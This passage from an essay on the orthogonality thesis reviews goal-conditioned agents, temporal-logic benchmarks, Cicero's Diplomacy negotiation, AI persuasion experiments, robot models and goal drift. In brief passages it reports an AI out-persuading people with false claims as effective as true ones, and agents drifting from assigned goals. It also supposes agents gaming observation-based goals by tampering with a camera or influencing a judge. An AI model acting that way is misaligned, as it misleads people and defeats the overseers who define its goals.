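An agent has more time to break a prohibition that never expires. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents broke such prohibitions in *SpecRLBench*. One of the agents was GenZ-LTL, from the same research group. Its policy receives only the current step of the sequence and treats avoidance as a hard constraint. The other two agents in the table below rely on thresholds that a designer has to set. The table shows the share of ZoneEnv runs in which each agent entered a forbidden zone.

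| Goal | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, unlike those in training | 11% | 13% | 1% |
| Endless: after each visit to one colour, visit another | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Endless: patrol several colours | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Endless: settle in one zone | 23% | 17% | 4% |

GenZ-LTL kept its violation rates low while still carrying out its tasks. On patrols, its runs that broke no rule completed 55 circuits on average, compared with 45 for DeepLTL. So an agent can obey these prohibitions and still do the rest of the job, and most of the other two agents' violations come from how those agents work.

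Longer runs account for some of the increase. GenZ-LTL took about 500 steps to complete the finite goals. When the goal was to settle in one zone, its rule-abiding runs met the condition about 8,000 times on average, or roughly once per step. If it had run a constant risk of 1 per cent per 500 steps, it would have broken the rule in about 15 per cent of runs of that length:

$$1-0.99^{16}\approx0.15$$

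The actual figure was 4 per cent. The endless goal was therefore safer per step for this agent than the finite ones, probably because a robot that has settled in a permitted zone rarely comes near a forbidden one.

Practice matters here too. On the patrol task in LetterWorld, DeepLTL had to avoid six letters at once, and it failed to do so in 37 per cent of runs. Jackermeier and Abate's training scheme for LetterWorld never included more than three things to avoid in a single step.

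In these experiments, a prohibition is part of a formula. A robot can also receive one in ordinary language. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a *safety filter*, a component that overrides a robot's actions when they threaten to break a constraint, and gave it the constraint as an input. Such filters are usually built for one fixed constraint. Theirs uses a value function of a kind designed for avoidance. If $\ell(s)$ measures how far state $s$ is from breaking the constraint, the value is the best worst moment that any policy can guarantee:

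$$V(s)=\max_\pi\min_t \ell(s_t)$$

At the fork described earlier, a one-way corridor on the left leads to C, and a safe tile next to C is on the right. A robot using this value would correctly turn right, because every run down the corridor ends in a violation. The filter reduced violations in simulated tasks such as wiping a table and stacking blocks. It transferred only partly to constraints it had not been trained on, even though these belonged to the same families as the ones it had been trained on.

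### Formulas unlike those in training

Guo and colleagues also compared finite goals from the agents' training distribution with goals from outside it. They added RAD-embeddings, an earlier method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues that trains a network to encode whole automata, freezes it, and then trains a policy on the encodings.

The unfamiliar goals also took about twice as many steps for the agents that could complete them. One rough correction treats each unfamiliar goal as two familiar goals in a row, so an agent's expected success rate is the square of its success rate on familiar goals. The last column gives that square.

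| Agent (in ZoneEnv) | Familiar goals | Unfamiliar goals | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 72% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% |

For DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, length alone could explain the whole drop. The two agents that encode an entire formula or automaton lose more than length could explain, probably because a new formula can produce a tree or automaton unlike any in training. DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL instead break the formula into steps of a familiar kind. Yalcinkaya and colleagues have since proposed training the encoder to give two automata the same vector if and only if they describe the same task. This should remove one source of error, though a correct encoding can still be new to the policy.

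Listing every way of satisfying a formula can take a long time. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports formulas for which DeepLTL could not choose a single action within ten minutes. The paper's agent, SemLTL, builds only the part of the automaton it needs and represents the current state for its policy by how much each possible observation would help.

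One example goal is to visit red at some point and eventually stay in yellow for good. SemLTL treats each requirement as a yes/no variable and calculates the share of combinations that satisfy the formula. At first this is one combination in four, or 0.25. After a visit to red, only the second requirement remains, and the share rises to 0.5. Red therefore gets a score of +0.25, and yellow gets 0 because it does not yet advance the goal. Other numbers encode that yellow will matter after red, so the policy can plan for it.

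LTL2Action and SemLTL make a clean comparison on finite goals because both keep track of the remaining formula and differ only in how they turn it into numbers. In LetterWorld, when the goal combined a sequence with one letter to avoid throughout, LTL2Action succeeded in 12 per cent of runs and SemLTL in 91 per cent. SemLTL succeeded in 99 per cent when the letter to avoid changed from step to step. Those goals were also shorter and had fewer alternatives, so the higher rate is only weak evidence that a permanent prohibition is harder.

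### Planning ahead and larger goal spaces

GenZ-LTL has the best record on unfamiliar goals, but its policy receives only the current step of a sequence. Jackermeier and colleagues tested the effect of this limitation at a fork between two one-way conveyor belts. Both belts pass the same places in the same order, but only one leads to the final destination, so an agent has to use the last step to choose its first move. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL chose correctly half the time. Agents that received the whole sequence generally kept high success rates, even with 32 steps.

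The same weakness appeared in a version of ZoneEnv where entering a purple zone removed all the green ones for the rest of the run. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 70 per cent of runs and StructLTL in 93 per cent. SemLTL succeeded in only 68 per cent even though it receives information about later steps, so receiving that information was not enough for its policy to learn to use it.

These failures matter for the orthogonality thesis because they look like failures to pursue a certain kind of goal. GenZ-LTL can reach each place on the belt and can follow long sequences elsewhere, but it doesn't use the later parts of the goal when choosing what to do now. StructLTL does, so the limitation comes from GenZ-LTL's architecture rather than from goals about sequences.

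Enlarging the goal space can also make agents less successful. In a third world, a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper between coloured regions. Jackermeier and colleagues increased the number of regions that agents had to learn about, but always tested them on goals about the same eight. With eleven regions, GCRL-LTL had lost most of its success rate, and StructLTL's success rate declined sharply beyond nine. Jackermeier and Abate had seen a similar decline in another simulated world when they raised the number of regions from 8 to 20 without changing the network or what the agent observed.

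The result seems to conflict with the finding by Andrychowicz and colleagues that agents learned faster with many goals. The goals in that study were positions in space, so practice reaching one position helps with nearby ones. A green region and a blue one may have nothing in common, so the agent has to learn about each separately. The result limits only orthogonality at runtime, since an engineer could still train a separate agent for each goal.

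GenZ-LTL avoided the decline because its designers simplify what the policy observes. At each step, a hand-written function replaces the colours with two categories, things to reach and things to avoid. GenZ-LTL satisfied all of the arm's standard finite goals with this function and 45 per cent without it, so its scores partly measure the designers' knowledge of the task. Such help is not essential for goals of this kind, since StructLTL satisfied 94 per cent with the full observation.

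All six methods in *Jaxolotl* also depend on a *labelling function*, which has access to the simulator's true state and reports at every step which letters or zones the agent is on. The goals are therefore about the simulated world itself, and the agents never have to judge whether they have succeeded. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the harder problem of having the agent learn what the symbols refer to. It identifies only one earlier method that does this and can also generalize to new tasks. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the tests on unseen formulas to teams of agents.

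### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

A designer can also widen the goal space by combining goals an agent has already learned. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Geraud Nangue Tasse, Steven James and Benjamin Rosman, 2020) shows how to do this without further training, provided each goal is a set of end states.

Suppose the robot on the four-by-four grid can choose where to stop. Each move subtracts 1 from its reward, and stopping on an acceptable tile adds 20. An ordinary value function gives one number for each tile the robot might be on, and combining these numbers for two goals can fail to lead the robot to a tile that satisfies both. Let goal $A$ accept (1,1) and (4,4), and let goal $B$ accept (1,2) and (4,4), so only (4,4) satisfies both. The values of $A$ and $B$ are 20 and 19 on (1,1), and 19 and 20 on (1,2). A robot that tries to keep the lower of the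 two values as high as possible will remain around these two tiles and never set out for (4,4).

Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by learning a separate value for each place where the robot might stop. Let $d(s,g)$ be the number of moves from tile $s$ to tile $g$, and let $T(g)$ be 1 if goal $T$ accepts $g$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Q_T(s,g)=20\,T(g)-d(s,g)$$

The values for separate goals can now be combined as follows:

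- for "$A$ and $B$", take the lower of $Q_A(s,g)$ and $Q_B(s,g)$;
- for "$A$ or $B$", take the higher;
- for "not $A$", take $Q_{\text{all}}(s,g)+Q_{\text{none}}(s,g)-Q_A(s,g)$, where "all" accepts every tile and "none" accepts no tile.

The robot then heads for the $g$ with the highest combined value. From (1,1), the tile (4,4) is six moves away and has a value of 14 for $A$ and 14 for $B$, so it also gets 14 for "$A$ and $B$". Every other tile gets 0 or less. For "not $A$", (4,4) gets $14+(-6)-14=-6$, which is correct, because the six moves would reduce the robot's total reward by 6 and reaching the tile would add nothing.

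The method works only if moves have predictable results and the goals differ only in what the robot earns when it stops. Negation also requires every tile to be either fully acceptable or not acceptable at all. If a second-best tile earned 10 under $A$, it would also earn $20+0-10=10$ under "not $A$", so it would be equally good for the goal and its opposite.

On the grid, the robot needs to learn only four goals to be able to reach any set of tiles: the eastern half, the northern half, the odd columns and the odd rows. Together they uniquely identify each tile, so their combinations produce all 65,536 sets of tiles, including the empty one. All of these goals are still target sets. Given the goal "not (2,2)", the robot must stop on some other tile but can cross (2,2) on the way, so negation in this sense does not produce avoidance goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues later combined such skills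 with temporal logic, which handles the order of events.

### Agents that accept any reward

Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier's *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced *forward-backward representations*, which let the user assign a reward to every state instead of only choosing a set of target states. The agent first explores without any reward and learns two functions, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The backward function $B(s')$ describes the state $s'$. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy labelled $z$. Training adjusts both functions until multiplying their lists item by item and adding the results gives the discounted number of future visits to $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data.

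When the user supplies a reward function $r$, the agent calculates an average over the states in its data:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s')\,B(s')\bigr]$$

Total future reward is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, and $F$ and $B$ together give the visits, so the total is approximately $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$. The agent takes the action with the highest total and needs no new training. A target-state goal is the special case in which only one state has a reward. A reward function can also easily express the robot's goal of reaching (4,4) if possible and otherwise (1,4), which no target set on the plain grid can express.

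If the lists are long enough to make the description exact, the resulting policy is best for every reward on states. Shorter lists lose information. Suppose that $B$ has four numbers, one for each column of the grid, and that the user rewards the two northern rows with 1 and the two southern rows with −1. The rewards in each column cancel out, so $z_r$ is zero and every action gets the same estimated value. The user therefore can't give the agent this goal, but could give it the goal of going east.

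Sixteen numbers, one per tile, would be enough to represent any reward on the grid, but a realistic world has far too many states to give each its own number. The learned features then blur fine differences between states. This may affect target states more than many other goals, because rewarding one exact state requires the finest possible distinction, while rewarding "stay in the northern half" requires only a coarse one. In this architecture, a goal does not become harder merely by being less like a target state.

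As with any Markov reward, goals about the past remain out of reach unless the state includes a record of it.

Meta Motivo, which Meta released in 2024, applies the method to a simulated human body and adds recordings of human movement to the training. A user can give it a pose to reach, a motion to imitate or a reward to maximize, such as one for moving at a certain speed. Meta reported that it performed competitively with methods built for particular tasks. Its raw scores on poses and on other rewards can't be compared directly, because distance from a pose and total reward have different units. Each score should instead be compared with that of the best agent trained on the same pose or reward. Training on the recordings may also make it better at goals that people's ordinary movements achieve, so differences in performance between goals could come from the training data rather than the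 goals themselves.

### Looking for a goal inside an agent

These experiments measure behaviour, so they do not show whether an agent has a general ability to plan that could serve other goals. *Searching for Goals* reports the finding, mentioned at the beginning, that a small agent had reflexes tied to particular goals. The agent was a network with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It received rewards for a fixed series of achievements and had no goal input.

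The experimenters first trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict the agent's current aim from its internal activity. These probes were accurate, but probes given only what was on the screen were just as accurate, because the situation usually makes the sensible next move obvious. Adding the first probes' directions to the agent's internal activity did not make it pursue other goals.

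Changing the weights worked better. The experimenters trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then transferred to the original agent only the weights that had changed most. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to perform as well as the retrained copy on the new reward.

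The experimenters doubt that this shows a clean separation between a small goal component and a large body of skill, although it seems to at first, and they call the evidence from the weights inconclusive. Different goals seemed to depend on different sets of weights, not on a common set that could serve any goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do, so the transfer may simply have strengthened its existing habits, such as approaching a nearby cow.

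The study examined only one agent, which never had to switch goals on request and so had little reason to develop a general planner with a replaceable goal. The study also cites work on another agent that learned to search many steps ahead without being given an explicit planner, though its environment did not allow anyone to redirect the search. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent that does well on long sequences must have encoded an accurate model of its surroundings, which a few reflexes would not require. Examining the inside of an agent such as StructLTL in a similar way would be more informative, because the conveyor belt results show that its first move can depend on a goal many steps away.

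## Goals that depend on other people or agents

Most of the agents described so far acted alone. The floor that the grid robot crosses, for example, does not react to the robot's goal. A socially defined goal, however, depends on what somebody else believes, chooses or accepts, and that person may have views about the goal.

### Belief, consent, promises and rank

Suppose the household robot lives with two flatmates, Ana and Ben. Four goals show what a designer would have to add to a description of the flat.

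| The robot's goal | Facts that the state must include | Who decides whether the robot succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ana believes that the boiler is broken | Ana's belief | Ana, if she reports it honestly |
| Both flatmates consent to the rota | What each accepted, what each knew, and whether each was free to refuse | The flatmates, guided by norms about what counts as consent |
| The robot keeps its promise to clean the kitchen by Friday | What the robot promised, what it did, and whether Ana has released it | Ana, guided by norms about promises |
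| The robot has the highest chess rating in the building | Every player's rating | Whoever runs the ratings |

Being believed is close to an ordinary target state, because Ana either has the belief at a given moment or doesn't. The robot can't observe this directly, just as it can't observe the diamond in the closed box. It can ask her, but her answer is only evidence of what she believes.

A target state that includes consent needs a record of the past, because the same two signatures can follow a fair discussion or a threat to lock the kitchen. Even a full record may not be enough. If Ben agrees at once, it won't show what the robot would have done if he had refused. Because consent depends on what could have happened, it is partly a modal task in Skalse and Abate's sense.

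Keeping a promise is a temporally extended goal, since cleaning the kitchen keeps a promise only if the robot made the promise first. Ana can also change what success requires. If she releases the robot from the promise on Thursday, it can leave the kitchen dirty without breaking it.

A rank depends on everyone else's results, so the robot can lose first place while it is switched off. A hundred robots could all have the goal of holding first place alone, but at most one could achieve it. This does not count against the orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals agents can have, not whether they can all achieve them.

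### The same target with different people

Goal-conditioned training normally assumes that the result of a move depends only on the state and the move, not on the agent's policy. Other agents can break this assumption by learning how the agent behaves and adjusting to it.

Suppose the robot's goal is to be in the same room as Ben. There are two rooms, and the robot and Ben each choose one at the same time. Ben knows the robot's habits but not its next choice. The table gives the robot's chance of success.

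| Ben's behaviour | Robot always picks the kitchen | Robot flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to meet the robot | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores the robot and flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Wants to avoid the robot | 0% | 50% |

The target is the same in every row, but whether it is easy or impossible for the same robot to reach, and which policy is better, depend on Ben. If the robot picks the kitchen with probability $p$, a Ben who wants to avoid the robot goes wherever it is less likely to be. The robot's chance is then the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is at most one half. The robot therefore needs to randomize to have the best chance of reaching its target, which an agent alone in a finite world that it can fully observe never needs to do.

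People may also respond to what they expect the agent to do later. Say the robot asks to borrow Ana's drill. Lending it is worth 2 to her if the drill comes back and −3 if it doesn't, and refusing is worth 0. If the robot returns things with probability $q$, she can expect

$$2q-3(1-q)=5q-3$$

so she lends only if $q$ is above 0.6. A robot that returns nine things out of ten gets the drill every time, and a robot that returns half of them never does, though both make the same request in the same room.

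This is a problem for hindsight relabelling, which uses records made under one goal to learn about another. The records of a robot that returns what it borrows show that asking works. If the robot uses these records to pursue the goal of keeping the drill permanently, it will ask for the drill and keep it, and Ana will then refuse its next request.

A designer can restore the usual assumption by treating Ana's rule as part of the environment and the robot's reputation as part of the state. The robot then faces an ordinary learning problem, but only as long as Ana follows that rule.

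### Physical goals about other players in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) fixed the behaviour of the other players in this way. Its environment, DeepMind's XLand, is a set of simulated three-dimensional worlds where two or three players move around and carry objects. Each player receives its own goal as an input and can't see the others' goals.

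The goals combine physical relations: being near something, being on it, holding it or seeing it, and the opposites of these. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. A typical structure is

$$g=(\phi_1\wedge\phi_2)\ \vee\ (\phi_2\wedge\phi_3\wedge\phi_4)$$

A player's goal could be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries not to be seen. A player earns a reward of 1 for each of the run's 900 time steps on which its goal is met, so it has to stay in a set of target states as well as reach it.

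About 200 basic relations, combined into goals with three options of three relations each, give more than $10^{18}$ goals and more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues then tested it on 1,678 new combinations of world and game. The agent played each combination with seven sets of co-player behaviour, including co-players that never moved and co-players that moved at random, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

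The agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of these tasks. Its median score was 112, where 100 is the estimated best score that a mixture of trained agents could guarantee with any co-player. Nearly all of the tasks in which it earned nothing were among those that depended most directly on another player, because the agent had to make that player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues class these tasks as impossible even for a human, because the co-player had no reason to cooperate.

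A friendlier co-player makes such a goal achievable. In one extra task, the agent had to get another player onto a certain floor, and that player always followed the agent around. The agent could have succeeded by walking there, but it failed because it could not see that the other player's goal was to stay near it and did not experiment to find out. This failure was therefore due to the agent, whereas the first failures, on almost the same goal, were due to the co-players. After 100 million more training steps, which took about 30 minutes, the agent learned to lead the other player to the floor in an easier version of the task.

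XLand's goals are easy to swap. In 500 simple tasks, researchers changed the agent's goal in the middle of a run, and it did almost as well as if it had started the run with the new goal. But the other players stood still, so we can't infer anything from this test about swapping goals among agents that respond. The goals also involve only physical relations, which the simulator checks, and never beliefs or agreements.

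### Agreements in Diplomacy

Agreements are central to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for supply centres on a map. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Their promises aren't binding, but they need each other's help because one player's unit can support another's. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero, a program that plays the game and negotiates in natural language (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

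Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a program. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. Among participants who played more than one game, it ranked in the top tenth.

To choose a move, Cicero has to predict how the others will respond. It assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do after a similar conversation. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a human would choose action $a$ after that conversation, and let $Q(a)$ be the action's expected value to the player. At each step of the calculation, the predicted probability is proportional to

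$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight human habits get. In a made-up example, England has promised to retreat. People who make such a promise retreat 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than retreating. The predicted chance of an attack is 22 per cent if $\lambda=1$, 40 per cent if $\lambda=0.1$, and 97 per cent if $\lambda=0.02$. A promise is therefore evidence of what a player will do, but a large enough gain from breaking it can outweigh that evidence.

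Cicero's plans change with the replies it gets. In one position, it offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85 per cent and pulled back its own fleet. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and kept its armies on the coast.

The human data mattered because skill at Diplomacy depends on who else is playing. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier program, which learned by playing against itself, was superhuman in two-player versions of the game without dialogue. It did poorly in games with several humans because the way it had learned to play did not fit their norms and expectations. A robot does not have to learn anyone's norms to reach (4,4).

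Cicero is good evidence that a machine can win people's cooperation when it needs to. But Cicero sought agreements as a means to controlling supply centres, which determine who wins. It chose its messages by considering the players' actions in the current turn, and did not model how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. So it did not pursue trust as a goal, let alone as a final goal.

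Cicero's dialogue model resembles a goal-conditioned agent. The planner gives it an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to, and the model writes a message to match. A different intent produces a different message in the same position. Experts judged 93 per cent of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents, but they did not assess whether the other player then made the intended move. The goal of the game was never an input, so nobody could set Cicero the goal of keeping every promise at the cost of losing, or of making Austria win. Its success therefore does not show that one social goal can be swapped for another.

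### Changing what people think

Language models can receive a different social goal for each conversation. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the statement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The four experiments, including one on donations, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

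| Human persuaders | Shift caused, in points | Further shift caused by AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Much of the AI systems' lead came from how much information they could send. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters.

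The persuaders argued for ten statements on ten issues, and AI outperformed people on all of them, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave one of the same models, Claude Opus 4.6, the goal of getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The same model could therefore pursue several goals about people's beliefs and one about their actions, with only the prompt changing.

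This is closer to a swappable social goal than anything in XLand or Cicero, but the range is narrow. All the goals involve persuading one stranger in one conversation. The debaters had chosen the ten statements they expected to argue most persuasively, and no two statements took opposite sides of the same issue. The results therefore don't show that a model could argue equally well for the reverse of each statement. The people in the study also had little reason to work out the persuader's strategy, whereas a Diplomacy player can lose territory by trusting the wrong ally.

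Success also depends on when somebody checks. Of the people who had opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Among those who replied when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. "Ana believes the boiler is broken" and "Ana goes on believing it" are different goals, and one conversation is much better evidence that an agent can achieve the first. The remaining effect does suggest that some people had changed their minds and were not only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

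A rating can't show whether somebody was well informed. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Ana's answer is a fair test if the robot's goal is for her to agree, but if the goal is informed consent, she may be unable to tell whether the robot has succeeded.

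### Whether a richer description is enough

On one view, socially defined goals are target states in a richer description of the world that includes beliefs, past agreements and norms. The opposing view is that these goals depend on meanings that no description of the state determines.

Abel and Ho separate the form of a goal from its meaning, which gives a way to compare the two views. Two goals written in different ways can have the same meaning, for instance if they rank the agent's policies in the same order, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. In these terms, the first view is that for every social goal, some target set over a rich enough state ranks policies in the same order.

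The target "two signatures on the rota" does not capture consent, because it ranks threatening the flatmates as highly as persuading them. If the designer rules out threats, lying to the flatmates still meets the target. Ruling out such methods brings the target closer to consent, but a careless correction can make matters worse. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. Unless slower times also count against the runner, the best plan by this measure is to slow down and speed up repeatedly.

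The rota has the same problem. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each new agreement and can change the flatmates' minds once a week. Over ten weeks, it would get 1 for a single lasting agreement, but 5 for starting a quarrel every second week and then settling it. A penalty of 1 for each agreement that breaks down removes the advantage.

The richer description works well for rank, since the ratings and the rules settle who is first, and it also works for most beliefs. Promises are harder to describe this way. Suppose the robot cleans everything in the kitchen except the oven. Ana thinks it broke its promise, and Ben thinks it kept it. They agree about everything that happened, and neither was thinking about ovens when the robot made the promise. A complete record of events and thoughts up to Friday does not settle whether the robot kept its promise.

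A designer could add a rule that kitchens include ovens, or appoint Ben as the judge. The rule makes the goal definite but may not match what Ana and the robot would have agreed on if they had discussed it. Appointing Ben lets the robot succeed without cleaning anything, by influencing him, much as an agent with an observation-based goal might tamper with its camera.

A defender of the first view can reply that the state should also include how Ana and Ben would resolve the disagreement if they talked it over. This works if they would always resolve it the same way. If the outcome depends on who speaks first or what mood they are in, the state does not determine whether the robot kept its promise. The first view is therefore convincing for some social goals but has not been shown to cover all of them.

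If the first view is right, agents that reach target states give the orthogonality thesis some indirect support here too. The remaining difficulties would be the practical ones of inferring hidden facts about people and predicting how they will respond to the agent. XLand and Cicero suggest that both can be hard even when the rules are clear.

If the second view is right, an agent's success with fixed targets is little evidence that it could have goals about promises or consent. The thesis could still be true, since people want to keep their promises without a full definition of what that involves. But an agent with such a goal would need to understand how people settle unclear cases, so very simple agents could not have it. Bostrom's version of the thesis allows for this limit.

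## Evidence from robots and language-model agents in use

A promise is hard to describe as a set of target states, but it is easy to state in a sentence. Many robots and software agents now take their goals as sentences, so a user can give them "clean the kitchen by Friday", "keep the living room warm" and "don't wake Ben" in the same way. If accepting a sentence were enough for having the goal, these systems would settle the question of what range of goals they can have.

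The evidence has to come from what the systems do after they are given a goal. Being able to type a goal into the text box isn't enough, because a user can also type Yudkowsky's contradictory goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

### How a sentence becomes an input

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model built by the company Physical Intelligence. One example prompt contains a task ("peel vegetables"), a next step ("pick up the peeler"), a run length (8,000 time steps), a quality score of 5 out of 5, and an instruction to make no mistakes. The model takes this prompt and recent camera images as input and outputs the robot's next 50 small movements.

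In ordinary goal-conditioned learning, a goal comes with a test that returns 1 or 0 for each state. Here there is no such test. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the movements in a large set of recordings as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,C)\bigr]$$

where $a$ is a stretch of recorded movement, $o$ is what the robot had recently observed, and $C$ is the prompt attached to the recording. "Peel vegetables" therefore means, roughly, whatever robots did in recordings with that label. Some of those recordings show failures, and the quality score and mistake label let the model tell them apart from the good ones. Because the labels describe how a run went as well as what it achieved, the prompt can ask for more than an end state.

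However, another part of the system does use target states. A second model can turn the current step into pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later, and the robot works towards those pictures. The robot gets new pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds. In training, many of the pictures were frames that the robot had recorded later in the same run, much as in hindsight relabelling. If the instruction is to wipe the table without touching the vase, a picture can show a clean table with the vase in place, but it can't show whether the gripper brushed the vase on the way. The pictures are optional, so this limitation doesn't apply to every run.

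A language-model agent has even less structure. The model receives a text that begins with its instructions and writes either a message or a command such as "open this file". A program around the model runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. The goal is one passage in this growing text. Usually the model also decides when the job is finished, whereas the grid robot's run stopped when it reached the right tile.

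### Success at reaching, ordering and staying

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. One test was to fold a shirt with a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no laundry recordings. The model succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded in 80.6 per cent.

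In the tests most relevant to the orthogonality thesis, the robot was told to do the opposite of what the recordings showed. In the recordings, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub. Ai and colleagues told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models struggled with such instructions, which suggests that seeing a dirty table triggered a habit regardless of the instruction, like the reflexes in the small Craftax agent. π0.7 did much better, though it needed the generated pictures to succeed at another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge. Its behaviour can thus depend on the instruction even when the instruction conflicts with habit, at least for these goals, which are still about where objects end up.

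The evidence about order is less direct. In 14 scenarios set in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, the robot had to follow between three and six instructions in a row. It did well, but its score is the share of individual instructions it followed. If failures are independent, a robot that follows 90 per cent of instructions completes a sequence of six only 53 per cent of the time ($0.9^6$). For longer jobs that were new to it, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, the overall instruction was not enough, and a person had to coach the robot through the steps. The researchers then trained a second policy on the coaching to issue the steps, so the order comes from a planner, as it did with the waypoints on the grid.

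*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version of the language model Gemini with extra training to act in video games and other virtual worlds, where it sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. In the worlds it trained in, its average success rate is about twice that of its predecessor and close to that of experienced human players. Two Gemini models without the extra training succeeded on only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of the tasks in the automatic tests. Those models can fluently discuss instructions like the ones in the tests, so understanding a goal is clearly separate from being able to pursue it.

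The team also tested sequences of instructions, but the test program supplied each instruction only after the agent had completed the previous one. The agent had to succeed at every step but did not have to remember the order. Human players received the whole list at the start.

Some tasks require the on-screen sign of success to remain for several seconds, and others limit the agent to a few actions after it finishes. The training data included examples of doing nothing once a task was complete, which is practice at a maintenance goal, though a very short one.

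SIMA 2's training also used success tests. After learning from recordings, the agent practised on tasks that each came with a program to check the result. In commercial games, the evaluation programs often look for certain words on the screen, so the goals they score are observation-based. In another experiment, a Gemini model watched videos of the agent's attempts and scored each from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. This method can provide a test for nearly any task described in a sentence without a programmer having to write one, but the test measures whether another model rates the video as a success.

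*SIMA 2* and *π0.7* both used instructions that their developers had chosen. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) warns that most results in the field come from small, hand-picked sets of instructions and may overstate how flexible the robots are. It also says that current models can't reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands. None of the results above concerns a lasting prohibition or a condition to maintain for hours, so the experiments with temporal logic are still better evidence about those goals.

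### Whether an assigned goal lasts

An agent can gradually stop pursuing its goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by giving agents a goal, then exposing them to competing goals or having them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the first. They compared the agents' later behaviour with a neutral baseline.

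The baseline separates drift from incompetence. In a made-up example, an agent has to spend a budget on cutting a firm's emissions. It spends 5 per cent of the money on other things when under no pressure and 30 per cent after a long series of messages urging it to raise profits, so only the extra 25 percentage points count as drift.

The runs were over 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so a 200-token instruction would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the text. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and were under pressure to change course. The researchers found signs that the drift arose because agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern they saw in the text as it grew longer.

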